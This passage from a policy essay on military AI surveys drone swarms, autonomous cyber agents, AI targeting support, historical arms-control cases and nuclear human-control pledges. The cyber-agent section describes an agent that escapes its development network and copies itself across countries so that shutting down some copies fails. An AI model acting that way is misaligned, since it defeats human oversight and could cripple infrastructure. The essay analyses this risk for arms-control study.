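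Large swarms remain unproven. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that Ukrainian units usually flew three to eight drones in coordinated attacks. Since 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted a system in which one large drone would direct up to ten small ones, but Bondar found no verifiable evidence that it had entered service. Aguirre's swarm of 200,000 is far larger than anything seen in the war. However, his attack would not need much coordination if each drone could find its own victim, so progress in target selection matters more to his estimate than progress in swarming.

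Range is also less of an obstacle than before. The Strategist describes Ukrainian drones that strike more than 100 km away and lock on to their targets at the end of the flight. By August 2026, Ukraine was building about 300 long-range drones a day and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). These aircraft are much larger than the drones in Aguirre's estimate, so their range does not show that a $100 drone could fly as far. But an attacker can carry short-range drones close to the target. In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine hid FPV drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked air bases that housed long-range bombers.

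Defences have also improved. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how Ukraine moved from expensive missiles to a mix of sensors, mobile gun teams and cheap interceptor drones. A city at peace would have few of these defences, and its residents would have little warning of an attack.

Industry could therefore supply enough drones for an attack on the scale that Aguirre describes, but no army has shown that it can make $100 drones that reliably find and kill people by themselves. Such drones would be destabilising even if they never reached the million-death threshold.

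Swarms could also make war more likely. *Position*, a 2024 paper on autonomous weapons by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, argues that replacing soldiers with machines puts fewer lives at risk and so makes it politically easier to start a war. Ukraine offers only weak support for this, because drones have not kept soldiers on either side out of danger. Kostiuk and colleagues attribute more than 70% of front-line casualties in 2025 to drones. Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian long-range bombers, suggests a more direct danger. Some of those bombers can carry nuclear weapons, so a similar raid in a crisis between nuclear powers could look like the start of an attempt to disarm one of them.

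### Autonomous cyber agents

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that autonomous cyber weapons are more dangerous than physical ones because anyone can copy software, while drones need factories, batteries and explosives. It defines a military AI cyber agent as an AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations by itself. When the paper was written, there was no public evidence that any state had used one.

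Dubber and Lazar argue that existing AI tools can carry out most stages of a cyber attack with little or no human help. The tools are weakest at running a whole operation reliably, from a general instruction to the final result. They consider this a problem of combining existing parts, and expect states to solve it long before anyone builds an AI more intelligent than humans.

They then explain that states would aim such agents at infrastructure because threatening to cut off electricity, fuel or water lets a government coerce its rivals, even if its conventional forces are weaker. A state could also set an agent to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership, as the Soviet Perimeter system would have done with nuclear missiles. This would appeal to smaller powers that cannot afford a nuclear deterrent. Governments that fear falling behind might put agents into service before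 testing them properly.

The last step concerns loss of control, which could happen after a state deploys an agent, or earlier if the agent escapes from the network where engineers are developing it. A malfunctioning drone, which Dubber and Lazar compare to an industrial accident, eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. A cyber agent, however, might copy itself to computers in many countries, either by design or because copying helped it reach its goal, so shutting down some copies would not stop the rest. Defenders might never be sure they had removed every copy.

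Dubber and Lazar answer several objections, including that AI systems are too fragile to work without supervision, especially when an enemy tries to deceive them. They reply that computer networks follow precise rules, which makes them easier for software to interpret than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs, caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. These cases show that crude software can do great economic harm, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that has to keep operating for months while defenders hunt it.

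Another objection is that defenders would notice AI models spreading because the models are so large. Dubber and Lazar point to thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks without being detected in time. But an agent would also have to run on the computers it reached, and heavy use of scarce processors is harder to hide than a single transfer. Dubber and Lazar concede that running one model across distant machines would be slow and unreliable with current methods, though they expect engineers to solve this within a few years.

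Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban on AI cyber agents would work. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and if a state revealed the software flaws its weapons exploit, others would repair the flaws and make the weapons useless. The code can also leak. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, criminals and other attackers soon had them. Dubber and Lazar therefore recommend that states keep AI cyber agents away from proxy groups, improve their defences and maintain manual controls for water and power.

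These agents would meet the test for a destabilising use mainly because of the risk of escalation. If one spread into a rival's power grid by mistake, the rival's leaders would see an attack on their infrastructure and might not believe it was an accident. The death toll is harder to estimate. Dubber and Lazar call the risk catastrophic but do not calculate how many people a long power or water failure would kill.

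### How faster targeting weakens human review

Decision-support systems can look safer than autonomous weapons because they leave the formal decision to a person, but their effect depends on how much time that person has. Suppose ten officers each spend ten hours a day reviewing proposed targets. They have two hours for each target if analysts propose 50 a day, but 12 minutes if software raises the number to 500.

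Errors can then grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of the proposed targets are wrong in both cases, and that officers catch 80% of the errors when they have two hours but only 40% when they have 12 minutes. They would miss one of the five errors among the 50 targets, and 30 of the 50 errors among the 500. Ten times as many targets would lead to thirty times as many mistaken strikes, even though the software was as accurate as the analysts. An army could avoid this problem by hiring more reviewers or limiting the number of targets.

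Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, is the best-known case of AI-based battlefield decision support. The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses Gospel, an AI program that recommends targets. Claims about another program, Lavender, rest largely on an April 2024 report by the Israeli magazine +972, which interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

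Even for Gospel, outsiders know little about how the system produces its recommendations. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) notes that public reporting does not make clear what data Gospel uses. Without reliable records of the data behind a recommendation, commanders cannot explain why a strike took place or learn from a mistake.

Ukraine's government openly supports Delta, a system that combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors. Kreps describes how developers added automated target recognition and other features while units were fighting, with updates arriving within days. Kostiuk and colleagues found that AI's main value in the war was faster decisions, and that humans kept control of lethal decisions. Their account relies partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and companies, who know the systems well but have reasons to present them favourably.

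Rapid software updates make responsibility harder to trace. An engineer may change the confidence threshold at which the software flags a vehicle as a target, an analyst may pass on the result, and a commander may approve the strike because the analyst raised no doubts. If the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance, each can blame someone else. NATO members also apply different confidence thresholds and rules, so two allies could look at the same data and disagree on whether to fire.

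Military operators made mistakes under pressure before they had AI. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. Investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, but its operators had misread the information under stress. Kreps recommends common rules on when a human must review a system's recommendation, as well as a record of the software version and evidence behind each recommendation. Such rules would help only if officers had time to follow them.

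Competition makes it hard to protect time for human decisions. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian drone companies, told NPR that a country would lose if it refused to use AI for decisions while its enemy did not, because human control takes minutes or even days. This is a serious argument for a country under invasion. But if two nuclear powers each sped up their targeting to keep pace with the other, both would have less time to negotiate. Decision support in Gaza has raised grave questions about the laws of war without bringing major powers into conflict. The same software would be far more destabilising in a war over Taiwan, where a mistaken strike on a command post could affect nuclear forces.

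### Comparing the uses

The following comparison includes AI in nuclear command. The entries are judgements, and no state is known to have used swarms or cyber agents on the scale described.

| Use of AI | Scale of harm | Speed | Attribution | Ease of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Possibly millions of deaths | Minutes from warning to launch | Usually clear for a missile, but unclear if a third party plants a false warning | Low, since only nine states have nuclear weapons |
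| Drone swarms | Possibly tens of thousands of deaths in one city | Minutes to hours, after months of production | Uncertain, because wreckage may not show who launched the drones | High for the drones, lower for reliable autonomous targeting |
| Cyber agents | Unknown, with most deaths likely to come from failures of power or water | Seconds to hours, possibly after months in hiding | Difficult, and often slow | Very high once the code leaks |
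| Decision support | Depends on the strikes that commanders approve | Minutes or seconds of review for each target | The attacking state is usually clear, but the person responsible may not be | High, because much of the software is commercial |

Drones will be hard to contain because their parts are widely available. Bondar identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, and more than half came from US-based companies despite sanctions.

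Analysts disagree about which use is the most dangerous. Maas and colleagues rank AI linked to nuclear weapons well above swarms because a nuclear war could kill far more people. Aguirre gives more weight to how cheap and accessible swarms could become. Dubber and Lazar consider cyber agents the neglected danger, partly because nuclear-armed states have already said they want to keep AI out of launch decisions.

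The disagreement is partly about whether to judge a use by the worst harm it could do or by how likely that harm is. It is also about how far promises on launch authority reduce nuclear risk, since several pathways to nuclear war begin outside the launch decision. A cyber agent that strayed into a nuclear warning network would belong in two rows of the table.

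## What earlier arms control shows about which limits hold

The harm a weapon does has never determined whether states will limit it. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive than poison gas, yet the nuclear powers keep them while almost every state has renounced gas. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) explains such differences by whether governments want a limit (desirability) and whether they can keep it (feasibility). A longer version of the study, the Center for New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), contains much of the historical evidence.

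### Why governments want a limit

A government weighs a weapon's usefulness in battle against the horror or instability it causes, and horror counts for little if the weapon is useful enough. Popes forbade the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, perhaps because a barely trained commoner could kill an armoured knight with one. Armies wanted crossbows for the same reason, and by the end of the twelfth century they used them widely. The saw-backed bayonet was much less useful, and Germany withdrew it during the First World War without any treaty, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with one.

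Governments are more willing to ban a weapon if the injuries it causes seem to serve no military purpose. In 1867 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded when it hit a person. An ordinary bullet was enough to put a soldier out of the fight, so the explosion mostly added suffering. Russia called a conference the next year, and the European powers agreed to ban explosive bullets and shells lighter than 400 grams.

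Fear of instability can lead governments to give up even useful weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. These missiles could reach their targets within minutes, which made any false alarm more dangerous.

Governments also hold back when the enemy can retaliate in kind. The political scientist James Morrow studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. Germany bombed Warsaw heavily in 1939, when Poland could do little to retaliate, but Hitler at first kept his bombers away from British cities because Britain could bomb German ones. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that fear of retaliation does far more to secure compliance than an agreement's legal status.

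One weakness of this account is that military value is easiest to judge after a limit has held or failed. In 1915, Germany hoped that gas would break the deadlock in the trenches. By 1939, the gases were deadlier, but governments expected less from them because they knew that gas killed few troops who had masks. The powers fighting in Europe left huge stocks almost unused on the battlefield. Many military uses of AI are closer to gas in 1915, because nobody yet knows how useful they will be. A government that hopes they will bring a decisive advantage has little reason to give them up before finding out.

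### Why some limits are easier to keep

A limit is easier to keep when everyone can tell whether someone has crossed it. The CCW, the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, at first allowed anti-personnel mines near towns if soldiers marked the minefield or an enemy military target was close by. Many forces ignored these conditions, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. In 1997, 122 states signed a treaty that banned anti-personnel mines altogether, and by 2022 states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million from their stocks. The United States, Russia and China never joined, however, and even a clear ban can still lose support when a weapon's military value changes. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty.

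Governments must also be able to make their own forces comply. In the summer of 1940, Britain and Germany were both trying to confine their bombing to military targets, although their bombs often missed. On the night of 24 August, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the attacks on London known as the Blitz, and the restraint ended. An autonomous weapon that misidentified its target could likewise break a limit without its government deciding to.

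Each side also needs some way to check that the other is complying. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, the Soviet Union wanted every installation there open to inspection. The United States refused, partly because inspectors would have gained access to its non-nuclear military sites. It argued that a nuclear base on the ocean floor would be too large to hide easily, and the two governments agreed to rely on their own observation. Such observation would not work for a drone whose software chooses its targets, because it can look exactly like one that a pilot steers.

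Agreements are also easier to reach and keep when they need few members. The INF Treaty needed only two, which helped the superpowers conclude it. But it left China free to build the missiles they had given up, and both Russian and American officials came to complain about this. Russia tested a banned missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. A limit on armed drones would need many more members because so many countries can make them.

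### Blinding lasers: a narrow ban made early

By the early 1990s, the United States and China had prototypes of portable lasers that could permanently blind soldiers at a distance. In October 1995, the members of the CCW adopted a protocol against such weapons before any army had deployed them widely. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions.

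The protocol leaves a great deal legal:

- lasers that measure distances or guide weapons to a target
- "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily
- lasers that damage sensors and other optical equipment
- permanent blindness as a side effect of a lawful use of lasers, although forces must take feasible precautions against it
- lasers that blind only people looking through binoculars or telescopic sights, since the ban protects the naked eye and eyes with ordinary glasses or contact lenses
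- the development, production and storage of blinding lasers, since the protocol covers only use and transfer.

In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre judged the ban on blinding lasers a success. Armies had given up little, because dazzlers can also temporarily disable an enemy. Still, the Center for a New American Security thinks blinding lasers would have had some military value and that many armed forces could have built them.

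It also helped that negotiators banned laser weapons designed for a particular purpose rather than limiting a laser's power, since engineers might soon have made any power limit meaningless. The 1868 agreement on explosive bullets shows the advantage of defining a ban by purpose. Armies now routinely fire explosive and tracer rounds lighter than 400 grams, which breaks the letter of the agreement, but they have generally kept to its purpose by avoiding bullets meant to explode inside the body.

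A ban based on a weapon's purpose is hard to verify. The protocol on blinding lasers provides for no inspections, and a state could describe a blinding laser as a weapon against sensors. Such a ban is most likely to hold while no army badly wants the weapon.

### Multiple-warhead missiles: a limit that came too late

A missile with a single warhead can destroy at most one enemy missile in its silo, so an attacker uses up at least as many missiles as it destroys. An attacker whose missiles each carry several separately aimed warheads can destroy more missiles than it uses. If two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile, an attacker can aim two warheads at every enemy silo using only 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. Each side then has a strong reason to fire before it loses its own missiles.

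The United States and the Soviet Union had a chance to prevent the deployment of missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads when they opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. The Americans had first tested such missiles only the year before, and the Soviets had not tested any. But the SALT I agreement of 1972 limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, and left each side free to put as many warheads on a missile as it could.

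The United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban missiles with multiple warheads partly because the United States was ahead. Many American officials did not want to give up the lead, and they valued extra warheads as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The two governments also disagreed about how to verify a ban. In 1970 Washington proposed to ban both testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory. Moscow rejected the inspections, and a test ban would have left it permanently behind. Moscow proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let it catch up. Washington objected that it could not detect secret production. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile.

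The United States deployed its first multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, but the Soviet Union followed within about five years with larger missiles that could carry more warheads. American strategists then began to fear that their own silos were vulnerable. Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple-warhead missiles.

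The SALT II treaty of 1979 partly solved the problem of counting. Once a state had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, whatever it carried. But the treaty never entered into force, and by 1979 both the United States and the Soviet Union already had hundreds of these missiles.

The same difficulty could arise with AI. A country that leads in a military use of AI will be reluctant to ban it, and a country that is behind will reject a ban that keeps it behind. By the time they are level, both may depend on the technology.

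### Submarine rules: a limit that collapsed in use

Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship had to warn an enemy merchant ship before attacking it, and had to search it and bring its crew to safety before sinking it. Surface warships could do this, but a submarine relied on hiding, had no room for another crew and was easy to ram or shell once it surfaced.

Early in the First World War, German submarines followed the rules. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and it told their captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. A German commander who surfaced to give a warning therefore put his own crew in danger. Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in February 1915, and in May one of its submarines sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests led Germany to restrain its submarines for periods, until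 it began unrestricted attacks in 1917.

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed to abolish submarines. France and other countries replied that the problem was how navies used them, so the powers went back to regulating their use. A treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 again required submarines to bring passengers and crew to safety before sinking a merchant ship, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop.

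On the day Britain declared war in September 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to obey these rules. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and even unarmed ships could now report a submarine's position by radio. Within weeks, Germany permitted attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped or sailed without lights near Britain. The exceptions grew until every side attacked merchant ships freely. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

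The rules on submarine warfare failed because a submarine that obeyed them lost its main advantage and became an easy target. The Center for a New American Security suggests that a complete ban might have succeeded because it would have been as simple as a ban on gas. Germany's experience after the First World War gives reason to doubt this. The Treaty of Versailles forbade it to have any submarines, but it was building them again by 1935.

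A rule requiring officers to study each target for several minutes would face similar pressure from the competition for speed. It is more likely to hold if the extra time also benefits the army that takes it, for instance by preventing strikes on its own troops.

### Three lessons from nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control has a longer record than any of these cases, and *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Maas, 2019) draws three lessons from it.

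Norms can slow the spread of weapons once states build those norms into institutions. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many observers expected 25 to 30 states to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Only North Korea has ever withdrawn. The Center for a New American Security credits the treaty with containing or reversing nuclear ambitions in countries such as Libya and South Korea.

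The treaty did not achieve this alone. Several countries relied on American protection instead of building their own bombs, and bombs are difficult to make. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describes the stigma attached to nuclear weapons as only one of several safeguards against their spread. The Missile Technology Control Regime shows how much technical difficulty matters. Its members have agreed since 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and large drones, but the regime has struggled because so many countries can now build drones. Technical difficulty would also do less to support a norm against a military use of AI.

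Maas also argues that organised communities of experts can prompt arms control. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the federation in November 1945, within months of Hiroshima. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that American strategists and scientists had developed the idea of nuclear arms control, brought it into government and helped spread it to the Soviet Union. In 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. Their work gave diplomats a technical basis for the talks that led to the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

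Experts have also had less success in some cases. Before the first bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites a study by Katja Grace which found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Experts seem to have the most influence when governments already want an agreement but do not know how to make it work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls on AI researchers to take up this role. McNamara observes that commercial interests influence AI experts more than they did nuclear scientists on government programmes, so AI researchers may find it harder to be independent.

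The third lesson is Maas's warning that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate, because he expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to the normal accidents that Perrow described.

An accident in Greenland shows how a safety measure can create danger. The US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule, so that the crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact with the base meant an attack or only a broken communications link. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, carrying four hydrogen bombs. Their conventional explosives detonated, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan points out in *The Limits of Safety* that a nuclear explosion could have cut off contact with both the base and the bomber at once, which headquarters might have taken for a Soviet attack.

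Humans were in charge throughout, but this did not protect them from a combination of events they had not imagined. People have also prevented disasters, as Petrov may have done in 1983. The nuclear record therefore supports keeping humans in control, but their presence does not prove that a system is safe.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Critics doubt that nuclear history is a useful guide to AI. Few states have built nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium or plutonium that states produce in large, expensive plants. AI is software that people can copy, and most of its users are civilians.

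McNamara defends a limited use of the comparison but shares some of these doubts. He notes that once someone has paid for the original research, others can often reproduce an AI system fairly easily. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments have kept nuclear weapons under their own control. AI also affects so much of society that states will struggle to agree which dangers to tackle first.

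Other critics in Hatz's review point out that governments agree less about the risks of AI than they did about the risks of nuclear weapons after 1945. Disasters helped create earlier agreements. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) traces the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. AI has had no comparable disaster. The laser protocol shows that states can act before a disaster happens, though they had little to lose in that case.

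One reply is that advanced AI also depends on a scarce input. Developers train the most capable models on large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. McNamara suggests that governments could track these chips much as they track uranium. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* draws a parallel with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates nuclear export controls.

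Hatz cites a study by Girish Sastry and colleagues on the limits of the parallel with uranium. Chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they are not radioactive. If a developer releases a trained model, anyone can copy it, so controls on the chips that trained it come too late. The effect of chip controls also depends on the size of the AI system. Controls on advanced chips could slow a country that wanted to train its own leading model for cyber operations. They would do much less to stop autonomous drones, because Russia already builds drones with ordinary commercial electronics.

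States can limit how armed forces use a technology even if everyone possesses it. Hunters and police officers use bullets that expand inside the body, and Americans can buy them legally, but armies have generally kept to an 1899 ban on using them in war. In the same period, governments tried to limit gas, aircraft and submarines without restricting civilian chemistry or engines. Lamberth and Scharre argue that where these limits failed, they failed because of how the weapons worked in war, not because the underlying technology had civilian uses. The large civilian market for AI is a better argument against copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which depends partly on control of scarce material, than against limiting military use.

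Hatz argues that nuclear history can also be useful as a record of mistakes. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean. This obstacle would remain even if AI were as easy to count as missiles.

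McNamara suggests beginning without a treaty, through a Cold War approach called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT). One power voluntarily takes a step to reduce danger and presses its rivals to do the same. The United States tried something similar in 2022, when it promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Dozens of states made the same promise, but Russia and China, which had both carried out such tests, did not.

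## Promises and crisis channels between nuclear powers

A few governments first promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and then asked their rivals to follow, much as the United States did with its promise on anti-satellite tests. The nuclear promise has had more success with China, which has accepted part of it. Nuclear powers also use crisis channels, such as hotlines and regular meetings between navies, to deal with incidents that promises do not prevent.

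### The pledge on human control

In a joint statement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in August 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy, so the promise did not require them to change how they ran their forces.

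In February 2023, the United States included the pledge in a draft declaration on military AI that it wanted other states to join. The version those states endorsed in November omitted it. In May 2024, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, called on China and Russia to make the same commitment.

China accepted a narrower commitment. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but they signed nothing, and Biden left office two months later. In December 2024, Congress gave the American position a firmer basis in the annual defence law, which made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

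Russia has not joined either pledge. Its published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but that rule does not limit the use of software to advise him. India's doctrine leaves the decision to civilian political leaders, and Pakistan leaves it to a National Command Authority of senior politicians and officers. The seven promises of human control that Jensen and colleagues count may therefore differ a good deal in strength.

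Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea, by contrast, has a 2022 law that requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. A machine would not necessarily give the order, because officers could act on instructions received in advance. But like the Soviet Perimeter system, the law is meant to guarantee retaliation.

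### What the pledge leaves open

The wording of 2022 covers more of the steps from warning to launch than the wording of 2024.

| Use of AI | Statement of 2022 (Britain, France, United States) | Understanding of 2024 (China, United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting warning data | Humans stay involved if the action is "critical" | Not mentioned |
| Recommending targets or responses | Humans stay involved if the action is "critical" | Not mentioned |
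| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Human control |
| Carrying out the order | Humans stay involved if the action is "critical" | Not mentioned |
| Conventional or cyber forces that threaten nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The three Western governments did not define "critical", so one of them could use a language model to summarise intelligence for its leader and decide that the summary was background material, not critical. If the summary left out the one report that cast doubt on a warning, the leader would still control the decision but would make it on worse information. Human involvement can also fail because of automation bias and lack of time.

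Neither pledge restricts cyber agents that enter networks used for both nuclear and conventional orders, or software that tracks missile submarines. Both could give a rival a reason to fire early, but states that rely on such tools for conventional war would be reluctant to include them in a pledge.

An incident in spring 2026 shows how AI could bring two nuclear powers close to a clash even with humans in charge throughout. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, retells a CNN report of the incident. During the conflict between the United States and Iran, an intelligence analyst for American special operations forces used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the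 report and found it baseless.

CNN cited four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter, so the details remain unconfirmed. If the account is right, a human stopped the operation, but only after others had believed the report and acted on it. No pledge on nuclear use would have applied, because nobody was considering using a nuclear weapon.

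### The United Nations and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Many states without nuclear weapons, which would also suffer in a nuclear war, want the pledge to cover every nuclear power. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It called on states with nuclear weapons to keep these systems under human control. Nearly 120 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia.

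The two largest nuclear powers had different reasons to object. The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI in general. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Russia has long argued that talks on military AI belong in the CCW in Geneva, where decisions need consensus, so it can block them.

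Washington's vote did not withdraw its pledge to keep humans in control. A government can make that promise and still refuse to let other states define it or ask how the government is keeping it. Nuclear command is among the most secret parts of any state, and a resolution that began with human control could lead to demands for information about warning systems. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, so the vote mainly showed how many states wanted the nuclear powers to go further.

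The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences offer another forum. The latest took place in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. A text adopted at such a conference would carry more weight with the treaty's five nuclear powers, because each would have accepted it. But review conferences also work by consensus, so an unrelated dispute can block a sentence on AI. In 2022, Russia blocked the entire final document over passages on a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied. The treaty also does not constrain India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

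### How the Incidents at Sea Agreement works

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range. On two consecutive days in May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan. Neither navy wanted to stop watching the other, but both had reason to fear that a collision would lead to shooting. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which did not limit the number of ships or restrict where they could sail.

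The agreement works in four ways:

- **Rules of manoeuvre.** Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, including when one is spying on the other. They may not simulate an attack by pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Aircraft crews must approach with caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships.
- **Signals.** Crews use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do. For example, a ship in sight of the other navy signals that it is about to launch or land aircraft.
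- **Direct contact.** The navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, so a complaint does not have to become a dispute between heads of government.
- **Yearly review.** Officers from both navies meet each year to go through incidents and consider whether the rules are working.

Ordinary naval practice made this restraint fairly easy to observe. A captain could see how close the other ship was and where its guns were pointing, and each navy could collect photographs for the yearly meeting. Both navies also wanted their own ships to be safe, and one that harassed its rival could expect the same treatment.

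The agreement could not settle political disputes. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea off Crimea. The United States said its ships had a right of passage there, while the Soviet Union said they had entered its territorial waters illegally. The agreement's rules applied outside territorial waters and did not resolve this disagreement.

### The drone collision over the Black Sea

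Thirty-five years later, on 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. The United States said that the fighters repeatedly dumped fuel on the Reaper and flew in front of it, and that one then struck its propeller. The remote crew had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. It said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre and had been flying with its transponder off in an area Russia had declared restricted because of the war in Ukraine.

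The American military published a video two days later. It shows a fighter releasing fuel as it approaches. The picture then cuts out, and when it returns, a propeller is damaged. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the day after the collision, as did their most senior military officers, and no fighting followed.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement has rules for aircraft but defines them as "manned", so it did not cover the Reaper. Its definition of a ship likewise assumes a crew under naval discipline. Negotiators in 1972 had little reason to think about uncrewed vehicles, and the gap they left grew as navies and air forces bought more of these vehicles.

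An agreement covering uncrewed vehicles would have closed this gap. It could have required the Russian pilots to keep their distance and prohibited them from releasing fuel near the drone. It could also have given both sides a procedure for dealing with wreckage, since the Russians tried to recover parts of the Reaper. But the pilots appear to have harassed the drone deliberately, inside a zone whose legality Washington disputed, so a clearer rule might not have stopped them, though it would have made their conduct easier to condemn.

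The Reaper was also not autonomous, since a crew on the ground was flying it. The incident is therefore better evidence for updating old definitions than for a special agreement on autonomy. It may also suggest that uncrewed vehicles make a crisis easier to contain. In 2001, by contrast, a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days after their emergency landing.

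The loss of an uncrewed aircraft can bring states close to war. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, Donald Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off. He said the expected deaths would have been out of proportion to the shooting down of a drone. Because a drone has no crew, a government may be more willing to send it into a disputed area, and a rival may be more willing to attack it.

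### Proposals for an autonomous incidents agreement

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement for autonomous vehicles modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They were concerned that such a vehicle, unlike a captain, cannot use judgement in an unexpected encounter. It follows its program, and the other side does not know what that program contains.

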